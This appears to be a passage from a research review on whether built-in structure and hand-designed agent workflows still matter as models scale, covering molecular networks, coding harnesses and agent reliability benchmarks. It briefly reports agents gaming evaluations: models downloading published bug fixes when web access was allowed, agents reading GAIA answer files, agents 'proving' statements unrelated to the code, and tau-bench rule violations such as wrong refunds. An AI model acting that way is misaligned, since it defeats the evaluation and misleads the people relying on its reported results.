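Cutting the error to a quarter takes about 17,000 times the computation for the unconstrained network and 31 times for eSEN. On the fitted curves, the unconstrained network's error is 1.3 times eSEN's at 10^15 operations and 4.4 times at 10^17. GemNet-OC has a lower error than eSEN until about 10^16 operations and a higher error afterwards. This reverses the pattern Sutton describes, since the network with the more elaborate built-in geometry is less accurate at first and more accurate with more computation.

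But symmetry can't be the whole explanation, because EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotations, yet their values of gamma range from 0.173 to 0.403. Going from a network without symmetry to EGNN accounts for only about an eighth of the total increase in gamma. The rest seems to come from how much geometric detail a network can represent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also found that gamma rose within eSEN when they let it represent finer directional patterns.

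They also tried to give the unconstrained network the symmetry in other ways:

- They trained it for 100 passes on 1% of the data, with randomly rotated copies. The copies prevented overfitting, but gamma stayed at about 0.14 and eSEN's lead kept growing.
- They added a penalty for wrong predictions on five rotated copies of each molecule. This took six times the computation and left gamma unchanged.
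- They averaged the trained network's predictions over 32 rotations of each molecule. The error fell slightly, but larger networks improved no faster than before.

Operation counts may understate how long equivariant networks take to train, because these networks run inefficiently on graphics processors. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh therefore also fitted curves to training time on identical hardware, and the slopes still became steeper with more built-in geometry.

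### A transformer without built-in physics

Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, trained the architecture of Llama 2, a language model, on atoms instead of words. In a transformer, each atom takes in a weighted mix of information from all the others through attention, rather than from a fixed list of neighbours, and training determines the weights.

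The researchers first trained the model to predict positions, forces and energies as a sequence of rounded values, much as a language model predicts words, and then trained it to predict exact energies and forces. They compared their largest model, which had a billion parameters, with an eSEN network that had six million, using the same four million molecules and roughly the same computation, about 10^20 operations.

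| | Transformer | eSEN |
|---|---|---|
| Average energy error (meV) | 118.0 | 129.8 |
| Average force error (meV/Å) | 18.4 | 13.0 |
| Time for a system of 100 atoms (milliseconds) | 17.2 | 26.3 |

The transformer's energy error was 9% lower and its force error was 41% higher. It was faster despite its size, because today's chips and software suit transformers well.

The model also seems to have learned some physics. In its early layers, the attention between two atoms fell roughly with the inverse square of their distance, like electrostatic force, and in later layers roughly with the inverse of distance, like electrostatic energy. Attention dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms, where designers of message-passing networks usually set the limit for counting two atoms as neighbours. Attention in the later layers also reached further when an atom was isolated, which a fixed limit doesn't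 allow.

To test this against a known answer, Kreiman and colleagues replaced the energies with made-up ones that fell with distance at three different rates. Attention fell faster with distance when the energy did, and it matched the energy's rate more closely with more data and larger models. This is good evidence that a transformer can learn such a pattern, but it doesn't prove that a model whose attention resembles a physical law uses that law in its calculations.

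The learned symmetry is approximate. The researchers rotated the forces the model predicted for a molecule and compared them with the forces it predicted for the rotated molecule. The cosine of the angle between the two averaged more than 0.99, where 0.99 corresponds to about 8 degrees. An exactly equivariant network would have an angle of zero. The researchers also trained the transformer on randomly rotated molecules, so they still used their knowledge of the symmetry to prepare the data, even though they had removed it from the architecture.

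Simulations over time need more than a low average error. The force on an atom is determined by how the energy changes as the atom moves, which is why an isolated molecule's total energy stays constant. A network that predicts forces separately from energy can break this rule, and the total energy drifted substantially in simulations of five molecules that used such a network. Kreiman and colleagues fixed this by building the rule into the transformer. They calculated its forces from its predicted energy and trained it further.

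The model also made almost no use of spin, a quantum property of the molecule's electrons. The researchers suspect this is because high-spin molecules are very rare in the dataset. A chemist who studies such molecules would have reason to distrust the model, even if it is accurate on average.

### Why the two results differ

Extrapolated to 10^20 operations, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's curves give the unconstrained network about 27 times eSEN's error, whereas Kreiman and colleagues' transformer performed about as well as eSEN at that scale. The extrapolation goes far beyond the measurements, so the factor of 27 is not precise, but the difference between the two results is too large to ignore.

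The architecture is one likely reason. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's unconstrained network has five layers, and adding more made it worse, so its poor exponent doesn't imply a poor exponent for every network without symmetry. They also tried a plain transformer, but its error stopped improving early in training. Kreiman and colleagues' success suggests that the problem was at least partly how the transformer was trained. They started by training their model to predict rounded values, and found that large batches of molecules were important in the final stage. When training became unstable, they resumed it with smaller adjustments.

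The models also differed in size and in the number of passes they made through their training data. The largest unconstrained network had 79 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the transformer, and made one pass. The transformer made 70 passes through a smaller dataset across its two stages of training.

The result also depends on which error is measured. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh combined energies and forces into a single error, while Kreiman and colleagues reported them separately, and the transformer was better only on energies. Someone who mostly cares about forces could conclude from the same table that built-in geometry is better. The table also compares the two models at a single amount of computation, so it doesn't show which would improve faster with more.

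Badly chosen training settings could distort either result. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a study of networks that classify the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, found that the best batch size and learning rate (the size of each adjustment) change as training gets longer. A researcher who fixes them at one scale can mistake poor tuning for a poor exponent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tuned three of their four networks at a size of about a million adjustable numbers and took the settings for the fourth, eSEN, from earlier work. They adjusted the learning rate for larger networks but kept the batch size fixed. The particle study also found that results from small datasets are little help in predicting what happens with far more computation.

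Elhag and colleagues trained a plain transformer on the same collection, but added an objective that rewards it when rotating the molecule changes the transformer's internal numbers in a predictable way. With a million molecules, its average force error was 255 meV/Å, compared with 600 for the same transformer trained on rotated copies. With four million, its force error was still lower, but the energy errors were about equal. They report that after longer training it performed comparably to equivariant networks. Designers can therefore put knowledge of a symmetry into the objective instead of the architecture, although Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's simpler penalty didn't improve gamma.

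Settling the disagreement would require training both a well-tuned transformer and eSEN at many scales and comparing their slopes, which neither group did. So far, there is strong evidence that built-in geometry improves message-passing networks, but much weaker evidence that every network needs it.

### Colliding objects, petals and proteins

An earlier paper, *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024), compared a nearly standard transformer with one that had built-in equivariance to rotations, reflections and shifts in position. Both were trained on simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. They received the objects' positions at two moments and had to predict their positions at the next moment.

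The equivariant transformer had about half the error of the standard one at every budget from 10^16 to 10^19 operations. The exponent gamma was 0.236 for the equivariant transformer and 0.268 for the standard one, with overlapping margins of error. The symmetry therefore lowered the multiplying factor F but had no clear effect on gamma. This fits the common view that architecture changes the factor and not the exponent, whereas Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's results contradict it.

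A constant factor of two in error is still a large advantage, because the standard transformer, with a gamma of 0.268, needs about 13 times the computation to halve its error. However, Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and report that two models with the same count could differ by up to ten times in training time. Slow software could therefore cancel most of the saving.

They also varied the amount of data while keeping computation fixed. When data was scarce, the standard transformer fell much further behind the model with built-in symmetry, but training it on rotated copies closed the gap after thousands of passes through the data. The built-in symmetry still saved computation when data was plentiful.

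The standard transformer also had built-in structure. Both networks ignored the order in which they received the objects' surfaces, and both could move an object only as a rigid whole. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding one more assumption to a design that already had several.

Learning theory predicts that if the right answer stays the same under n different rotations, a network with that symmetry built in should need about one nth as many examples. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) tested this on a toy problem. Points lie in a ring divided into alternating sectors, like a flower's petals and the gaps between them, and a small network has to learn which kind of sector each point is in. With 12 petals, the network with built-in symmetry needed 400 examples to reach 80% accuracy, and a plain one needed 6,400. That is 16 times as many, near the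 predicted 12.

The exchange rate measures how this saving grows with the number of rotations. A rate of 1 means that doubling the rotations doubles the saving, as the theory predicts. Adly, an independent researcher, estimated a rate of 1.28, but the margin of error runs from −0.63 to 1.72 when it includes variation between training runs. A repeat with more closely spaced numbers of examples gave −0.82, with an even wider margin. Adly calls the study exploratory and chose this measure only after seeing the first results. The study is therefore weak evidence for the predicted rate.

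When Adly built in the wrong symmetry, with the same number of rotations but by the wrong angle, the network did clearly worse than with the right one. It probably also did worse than with no built-in symmetry, but the data don't establish that. The benefit therefore comes from the assumption being true, not just from restricting the network.

Adly also trained a plain network on all the rotated copies of each example and, when using it, averaged its outputs over the rotated copies of the input. This matched the network with built-in symmetry exactly, because the two procedures are the same calculation for this simple design. Without the averaging, the plain network never reached 80% with four or more petals, at any number of examples Adly tried. Building in a symmetry and training for it can therefore be nearly the same, and the guarantee depends on whether the finished system enforces the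 symmetry.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best-known practical case. AlphaFold 2 (2021) had rotational symmetry built into its architecture. AlphaFold 3 (2024) used data augmentation instead, and according to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers had found that built-in symmetry offered no benefit. This counts against the idea that serious scientific models need it. But AlphaFold 3 also predicts many other molecules and produces structures by a different method, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry.

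All these tasks have exact symmetries, and in all but protein folding, a computer can calculate the right answer for as many examples as available computing power allows. The results are average errors at the scales tested. The largest run, at about 10^20 operations, used roughly a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind the largest language models of 2024. French has no comparable symmetry that a designer could build into a translator, so even a large effect on molecules implies little about language.

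### Language models in place of specialised ones

Instead of designing or training a network for molecules, tables or road networks, one can also describe the data in words and give it to a language model. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, reviewed 186 papers to see whether this can replace models built for a particular kind of data, and found no general replacement. The papers cover nine kinds of data: tables, graphs, time series, images, chemistry, code, knowledge graphs (networks of facts), point clouds (sets of points in space) and protein structure.

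Rezaee's review distinguishes eight meanings of "replace". A language model might match a specialised model's accuracy, for example, but need far more data or computation. Rezaee also asks which part of a system makes the prediction. If a language model writes a program that calls a specialised model, the specialised model still makes it. The most demanding standard is structural replacement, under which the language model's outputs must follow the regularities that a specialised architecture would enforce, such as giving the same answer when someone renumbers the points of a graph.

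The most direct evidence comes from forecasting, where Tan and colleagues removed or replaced the language model in three systems. Across 13 datasets, the versions without it were usually more accurate and needed as little as a thousandth of the time. Shuffling the input data barely changed the original systems' predictions, although order is essential to a time series. The language model evidently contributed very little to these three systems, though it may contribute more to others.

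Fatemi and colleagues gave the same language model the same graphs and questions, and changed only how they described the graphs in text. Accuracy varied by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. This is a problem for reliability as well as accuracy, because users have no reason to expect the wording to matter.

Language models can outperform specialised methods on tables when there are only a handful of labelled examples, because they have already learned something about what the columns mean. The specialised methods overtake them as examples accumulate. The best result for language models is in chemistry, from MoLFormer, a transformer trained on 1.1 billion molecules written as strings of characters. On several of ten benchmarks, it beat networks that receive the molecule's graph. Smaller models of this kind handled rings and branches poorly, so scale may have made up for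 some of the missing structure.

Rezaee found the papers through 13 sets of searches and by following citations, then screened them alone. The search finds an estimated 85.8% of relevant papers. Rezaee's screening decisions agreed only moderately with an independent rater's, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Another reader might have included different papers or judged some results differently.

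The papers also have gaps. Of the 12 comparisons the review relies on most, only four report or control the amount of computation. Four of the 12 gave one side information that the other lacked. Direct tests of structural replacement exist for only three kinds of data: time series, graphs and raw images. Some of the evidence is also old for such a fast-moving field, so the review is a better guide to what researchers have demonstrated than to what the newest models can do. The figures for code, for example, come from a 2024 benchmark on which the best models correctly predicted what short programs do about two-thirds of the time.

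When a language model loses to a specialized system, the result is weaker evidence for built-in structure than it may seem. TabPFN, one of the strongest systems for tables, is a general network with little hand-designed knowledge of tables. It contains no language model and learned from a huge number of artificial datasets. Kreiman and colleagues' transformer likewise reads coordinates rather than sentences. A language model can lose to systems like these because text is a poor way to present the data, even if training works well.

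Researchers in several fields have responded by adding the missing structure back. SaProt, a model that reads proteins as strings of letters, has extra symbols for the protein's three-dimensional shape. Other researchers have a language model choose and run specialised tools to do the calculations, which Rezaee considers the area of real growth. One such system, MLE-STAR, finds existing machine-learning models, tests which of their parts matter and improves those. It earned medals in 64% of the data-science competitions its developers tested it on.

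## Experiments on hand-designed workflows around language models

A workflow is built around a finished model, so researchers can vary either one while keeping the other fixed. If Sutton's argument applies here, hand-designed steps, prompts and tools should help less as models improve. This has largely happened for fixing bugs, where a minimal loop now does about as well as full coding products, but not for every kind of task.

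### Rebuilding a program with and without a workflow

jq is a command-line program for searching and transforming structured data. In one task from ProgramBench, a set of 200 such tasks, an AI agent gets a working copy of jq without its source code and has to write a program that behaves the same way. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, describe how two systems handled it.

The first, mini-SWE-agent, is a minimal loop. The model writes a command, the loop runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model ends the run. On jq, it ran the original program 133 times, and its copy passed 1,602 of 6,491 tests. Hu and colleagues call this excessive probing, in which an agent uses up its budget on small details and then rushes to finish.

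They built the second system, NanoHarness, by adding parts to the same loop:

- tools for reading, editing and finding files
- a to-do list
- automatic shortening of long histories
- written guides that the model can open when it needs them
- helper agents, including one that studies the original program, one that compares the copy with it, and one that reviews the result

This system tried out jq only 43 times, and its copy passed 4,425 tests. The model still chose each action itself. *Pairing Matters* (2026) also describes stricter workflows, in which the order of the stages is fixed and the model only fills in each stage's output.

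Over all 200 tasks, NanoHarness raised the score from 42.9 to 50.3 with the model Qwen3.7-Max and from 45.1 to 51.4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some parts lowered the scores when Hu and colleagues added them alone. Shortening the history, for example, lowered them by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it removed requirements that the model needed later. To save money, the researchers limited each task to 300 steps instead of 1,000, which may exaggerate the benefit of a workflow that prevents wasted steps.

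### The claim that new models make workflows useless

The software developer Zmiev argues in *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory* (2026) that each new model makes existing workflows useless, and that people keep using them for months afterwards. For example, prompts that told a model to reason step by step became unnecessary once OpenAI's o1 did it without being told. Zmiev limits the claim to the most capable models and accepts that some guardrails remain useful.

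The results on bug fixing mostly support this. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the OpenHands workflow scored 13.6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.5 points higher with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports scores from 33.6% to 53.6% across workflows for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, although the later range covers fewer workflows. In Hu and colleagues' own experiment on 300 harder problems, the coding product OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by about 6 points with the weakest of five Qwen models and by 2.7 with the strongest. Among DeepSeek models, however, OpenCode helped the mid-strength ones most.

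The trend was the opposite on ProgramBench, where only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode than in the minimal loop. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern on GitTaskBench, where an agent has to work out how to use an existing code repository for a practical task. They suggest that developers may have trained recent models specifically on bug fixing, which would leave less for a workflow to add. Improving a model can therefore make one workflow unnecessary and enable the model to use another.

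### Coding products against the minimal loop

Zmiev also states that mini-SWE-agent did at least as well as Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks from 91 code repositories. Each entry attempts every task four times. But according to Epoch AI, a research institute, every current entry on DeepSWE's leaderboard uses mini-SWE-agent, so the leaderboard compares models and not workflows.

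Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, made the comparison on SWE-bench Verified instead. They also ran some combinations of model and workflow twice, because success rates vary from run to run. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with two figures for the combinations they ran twice. Each row covers 445 tasks, except the last, which covers 391. The table leaves out the 45 hardest tasks, which they analysed separately.

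| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5, 70.3 | 69.7 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 78.2 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7, 80.9 | 82.7, 84.0 | 82.9, 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 93.4 |

Averaged over these models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. On the 45 hardest tasks, with seven models, switching workflows typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same workflow changed the same share.

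The particular pairing of model and workflow still matters. Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode, apparently because OpenCode does not continue answers that reach the length limit. On the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did 14 points better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. With Opus 5.5, Claude Code beat the minimal loop by only 2 points, but the minimal loop failed on only 6.9% of the tasks, so Claude Code failed on over a quarter fewer. That result comes from single runs, and Anthropic makes both Opus 5.5 and Claude Code, so it may not apply to other combinations.

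The choice of workflow often affects the number of tokens (short pieces of text) a model uses more than its success rate. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three workflows on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between workflows 0.3%. But one model, Kimi K3, used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in the mini-SWE-agent workflow and half as many in Pi. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, while success rates differed by at most 8 points.

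Workflows matter more when resources are short. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens at a time. A workflow that shortened old results and intervened when the agent got stuck raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. Shortening the history did harm in Hu and colleagues' experiment, where the limit was 350,000 tokens, so the same technique can help or hurt depending on how much the model can read at once.

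### A simpler way to search for rules

*SimpleEvol* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of Sutton's argument. In one of its tasks, a language model writes a rule for repeatedly choosing the next city to visit, so as to make a short route through many cities. A program tries the rule on sample maps and reports the lengths of the routes, and the model then writes another rule.

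Earlier workflows organise this search in detail. EoH, for example, keeps a population of rules, selects among them, and asks the model for four specific kinds of variation. SimpleEvol shows the model its previous attempts, with their scores and error messages, and lets it decide what to try next. Zhu and colleagues ran SimpleEvol and three more elaborate workflows three times with each of ten models, allowing 820 rules per run.

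With GPT-5-mini, the strongest model, SimpleEvol's routes through 50 cities were 4.8% longer than near-optimal ones, compared with 5.5% to 8.0% for the other workflows. On a second task, planning delivery routes for 200 customers, SimpleEvol's advantage almost disappeared, with a gap of 4.26% compared with 4.28% to 4.46% for the others.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much each workflow gained from better models. They defined performance as roughly 1 divided by the gap, plotted it against the models' scores on general benchmarks, and fitted a straight line. For the city routes, SimpleEvol had the steepest slope (2.19) and ReEvo, the most elaborate workflow, had the shallowest (0.82). However, workflows that are already good get steeper slopes on this measure. If one workflow always leaves half the gap of another, its slope is twice as steep, even though a better model reduces both gaps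 by the same percentage. The direct rankings are better evidence, and SimpleEvol came first more often with stronger models, especially on delivery routes.

SimpleEvol is still partly hand-designed. When Zhu and colleagues stopped it from keeping the best rule found so far, the gap with GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, rose from 10.0% to 14.6% for city routes and from 3.1% to 11.5% for delivery routes. They did not repeat this test with a strong model, which might have kept track of its best rule without help.

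### Telling agents how to test

Luu, in *agentic testing*, asked agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to implement Zstd, a file compression format. Luu tried 26 prompts, one of which gave no testing advice. Most of the others named a technique or tool, such as test-driven development, in which programmers write tests before the code. Luu also tried four longer instruction files. Luu ran each condition 80 times at each of two effort levels and measured the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

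The prompt without advice did well above average, test-driven development did badly, and Luu's own short file scored highest. The exact order means little because, with 80 runs, the margin of error on each share can be up to 11 points either way. The joke instruction "Make no mistakes" scored slightly above no advice, though Luu found no difference in what the agents did.

Agents mostly failed to use the techniques properly. They used Verus, a tool that can prove that code matches a specification, to prove statements unrelated to the actual code, some of which just repeated the agents' own assumptions. They often got the order of a stream of bits backwards and missed the error because their test data was the same in both directions. When asked to use random testing, they generated varied but well-formed input in only 10 of 160 runs, and found real bugs in half of those.

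The trial is therefore good evidence against short, generic advice, but not against testing. Luu reports that looking at an agent's work and adding a few sentences often fixes the problem. Zmiev cites the trial as evidence that workflows make modern models worse, but the trial used only one model, so it can't show whether advice has become less useful over time.

### Questions about a company's data

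*What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer questions from databases. On one of its two benchmarks, a workflow designed for databases beat the general coding agent Codex when both used o3, a model from early 2025. With GPT-5.6 Sol, from mid-2026, Codex won on both benchmarks. On the other benchmark, it also needed about a quarter as many steps as with o3.

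The first comparison is not quite fair to the designed workflow. The workflow's full code is not public, so the researchers used a version that writes a database query and revises it once. This version lacks the original's steps for generating several queries and choosing among them. For the second benchmark, the researchers used the complete code of another designed system, DeepEye, so that result is more convincing.

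Over 60% of Codex's remaining failures with GPT-5.6 Sol came from misreading what a question meant or using the wrong data. The answer to a question about European revenue, for instance, may depend on which figures the finance department treats as official. Patel and colleagues conclude that designers should give agents a lasting store of knowledge about the data and stop building steps that compensate for weak reasoning.

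Their own experiment supports this only partly. They had GPT-5.6 Sol study records of 12 earlier questions, including which answers were wrong, then write instructions for itself. The instructions raised accuracy on 42 new questions by 19 points. But the researchers had told it not to name any datasets, and it wrote general rules, such as checking for ties at the cutoff of a top-ten list. A much longer file that described the data slightly lowered accuracy. The gain shows that advice based on a strong model's actual mistakes can still help it a great deal. Luu's file fits this explanation, since it also targeted mistakes Luu had seen agents make.

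In *The Humanoid Lesson*, the software engineer Davis (2026) replies that the missing knowledge is what has long been called tribal knowledge, which every new employee lacks. On this view, companies don't need new research and should just keep documents next to the code and update both together. Davis seems right that the problem is old. But the dispute is about what database researchers should work on. Both sides accept that a capable model still needs information that exists only inside the company.

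### Limits, missing facts and consistency

A better model also can't replace explicit limits on what it may access. Liu and Han's early runs allowed web access, and in 71% of attempts the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix for the bug they were supposed to solve. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. A more capable model might be better at finding the fix, so it would still need the block.

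An agent that reasons well can also fail because it lacks facts. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two workflows gave agents a different version of Node from the one used for grading. In 13 runs, an agent rebuilt a component for the version it had, and the grading program crashed. Tests supply facts because running the code shows what it does. In the same study, agents that tested after their last edit had about twice the odds of success, though this is a correlation and testing may not have been the cause.

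A workflow can also be useful without raising average success, for example when an auditor needs an agent to follow the same procedure every time. In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) had two small models calculate expected losses on loans and classify contract clauses, with 100 runs for each combination of model and task. Without a fixed order of steps, the models succeeded in at least 97% of runs, but only 42% to 91% of runs, depending on the combination, exactly matched the most common record. When Dhage fixed the order of the steps and allowed one tool in each, exact matches increased clearly in one of the four combinations and fell in two.

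The cause was the written plan, in which a model might write "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in the next. Dhage then required the plan in a fixed format, and 98% to 100% of runs matched. But the workflow now recorded a standard version of each plan instead of the model's own words, and in successful runs the tools, steps and outputs had already been nearly constant. Much of the improvement therefore came from standardizing the record, which may satisfy an auditor but is weak evidence that the agents behaved more consistently. One of the models also took over 40% longer with the workflow than without it.

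*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) suggests that better task specification is a simpler way to make agents consistent. Across six models, 19 tasks and 1,140 runs, the quality of the specification affected consistency more than the choice of model. Agents that used the same tools in the same order each time succeeded more often, while differences in the inputs they gave those tools did no measurable harm.

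## Whether trained models become more reliable as they become more capable

Workflows and clearer task descriptions would matter less for reliability if better models became dependable without them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents built from 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability.

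They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the remaining 24.

Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed details such as date formats, or made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They also asked the agents how confident they were after finishing. From all this they calculated twelve scores between 0 and 1, which cover four aspects of reliability:

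- Consistency is whether repeated attempts end the same way, take similar steps and cost about the same.
- Robustness is how much of an agent's accuracy survives tool failures, changed formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability is whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate, and whether it is higher for successes than for failures.
- Safety is how often an agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm this could do.

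### Scoring consistency

If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

$$(2p - 1)^2$$

| Successful attempts | Score |
|---|---|
| 100% or 0% | 1 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.64 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.36 |
| 60% or 40% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0 |

An agent that always fails gets a perfect score, because the researchers wanted to measure consistency separately from ability. Suppose two agents both have an accuracy of 60%. One always succeeds on six tasks out of ten and always fails on the other four, so it scores 1. The other has a 60% chance of succeeding on every task and scores 0.04. A company could use the first agent for the six tasks it can do, but could not rely on the second for any of the ten.

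According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the paper's results, the formula in the first version of the paper was wrong. It gave every task a zero unless all five attempts ended the same way, so four successes out of five scored no better than three. Four readers pointed out the error, and four successes out of five now score 0.36. The corrected score is slightly too high when there are few attempts. Five attempts can't split evenly, so a task with a true success rate of 50% scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

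The researchers also stopped agents from looking up the answers to GAIA. Agents had been able to open a file that contained the right answer, and some had gone straight to websites with copies of the benchmark.

### Which measures rose with accuracy

The table gives the correlation between each measure and accuracy, calculated from the tracker's scores for the 15 agents. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

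| Measure | Lowest and highest score | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match between confidence and success rate (calibration) | 0.36–0.93 | 0.91 |
| Share of tasks without a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 | 0.83 |
| Higher confidence for successes than failures (discrimination) | 0.54–0.75 | 0.53 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55–0.87 | 0.43 |
| Mildness of the violations that occur | 0.39–0.88 | 0.28 |
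| Robustness to reworded instructions | 0.76–0.96 | 0.12 |

Rule-breaking fell from 33% of tasks for the least accurate agent to 1% for the most accurate. But the remaining violations were not consistently milder, and on τ-bench the most common kind was a wrong charge or refund. A language model judged what counted as a violation, so these figures include its mistakes.

Discrimination measures how often an agent is more confident about a task it succeeded at than about one it failed. Guessing gives 0.5, and the most accurate agent scored 0.54. A person reviewing the tasks on which this agent was least confident would find only slightly more mistakes than in a random selection.

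Most agents handled tool failures well, but rewording the instructions often hurt their performance, and more accurate agents were hardly less sensitive to rewording. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between attempts. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

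Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. One plausible reason is that the airline booking system in τ-bench allows only a few actions, while the web searches in GAIA can go wrong in many ways.

### Whether reliability is just accuracy

The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, has a 0.92 correlation with accuracy. Someone could object that measuring reliability separately is pointless, since a more accurate model will also be more reliable.

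Part of this correlation follows from how the scores are calculated. Suppose an agent always says that it is 90% confident. If it succeeds on 30% of tasks, its confidence is off by 60 points and its calibration is 0.4. If it succeeds on 80%, its calibration is 0.9, although it has learned nothing about its own limits. Similarly, an agent that is almost always right has to be consistent. If its accuracy is a, its average outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², which is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.81 at 95%.

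The improvement is still real, because users benefit when a model's confidence better matches its accuracy, whatever the cause. Some of it is also more than arithmetic, since recent Claude models state more realistic confidence on both benchmarks, and Opus 4.7 is too cautious on GAIA.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that the objection holds only for a model that never fails, and that current models are far from that. The scores partly support them. Two agents with about 50% accuracy scored 0.55 and 0.67 for outcome consistency, and three agents with 79–80% accuracy scored 0.47, 0.50 and 0.88 for the mildness of their violations. Accuracy is therefore a good guide to whether a 2026 model is more reliable overall than a 2024 model, but a poor guide to how a particular model fails.

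Whether the gains are small also depends on the scale used to measure them. In *New Paper*, an essay on the first version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability within three years. They don't expect progress to follow that line, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also think unpredictable failures stop mattering for high-stakes unsupervised work only when accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%.

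A second study partly supports the objection. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran five versions of OpenAI's Codex agent repeatedly on 39 tasks that involve reproducing scientific results from published code. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent. However, the agents reported an average confidence of only 32.1% while succeeding on 93% of attempts, and none was better than chance at distinguishing its successes from its failures. Stated confidence followed the number of error messages an agent had seen, which was unrelated to whether it succeeded. But Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence on τ-bench, so a user can't correct an agent's confidence by always adding or subtracting the same amount.

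Average scores can also hide inconsistency. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran 50 tasks and found that the result varied on 18.0% of them for a GPT model called Sol and on 46.0% for Claude Sonnet. For every model, some successes became failures and some failures became successes, so the average barely moved. The two percentages are only roughly comparable because the two models started with different mixes of successes and failures.

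### Small changes to an instruction

IFEval is a benchmark of 541 requests with requirements that a short program can check, such as "write a blog post of at least 400 words". *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds nine variants of each request. Three are rewordings, three add a harmless extra requirement, and three change a detail, such as the length to "around 450 words". The resulting benchmark, IFEval++, gives a model credit only if it passes all ten versions of a request.

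GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original requests and 78.4% of the groups of ten, a relative drop of 18.3%. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have passed about 66% of the groups. Its failures therefore cluster on certain requests, which makes them somewhat easier to anticipate. Weaker models generally lost more, and the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%, a relative drop of 61.8%.

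More capable models thus withstood small changes better on IFEval++, whereas accuracy made little difference to robustness in the Princeton study. The two studies measure robustness differently. Rabanser and colleagues compare average accuracy before and after rewording, so an agent that fails on different questions each time can still get a perfect score. That agent would score very poorly on IFEval++, which also includes slightly harder requests among its variants. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of cases, but the original and all three versions with an extra requirement in 86.5%.

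Reliability on these requests also depends on how developers train a model. The version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters passed 71.0% of the groups, while the older Llama 3.1 of the same size passed 57.1%. When Dong and colleagues trained a small model on other variants of the same requests, its reliability rose steadily, while training it on general instructions slightly lowered it.

Qwen3-8B's stated confidence was little better than guessing at predicting which requests it would fail, with a discrimination of 0.55. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations from before it answered reached 0.76. The model evidently contains information about its likely failures that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

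### Fabrication and model size

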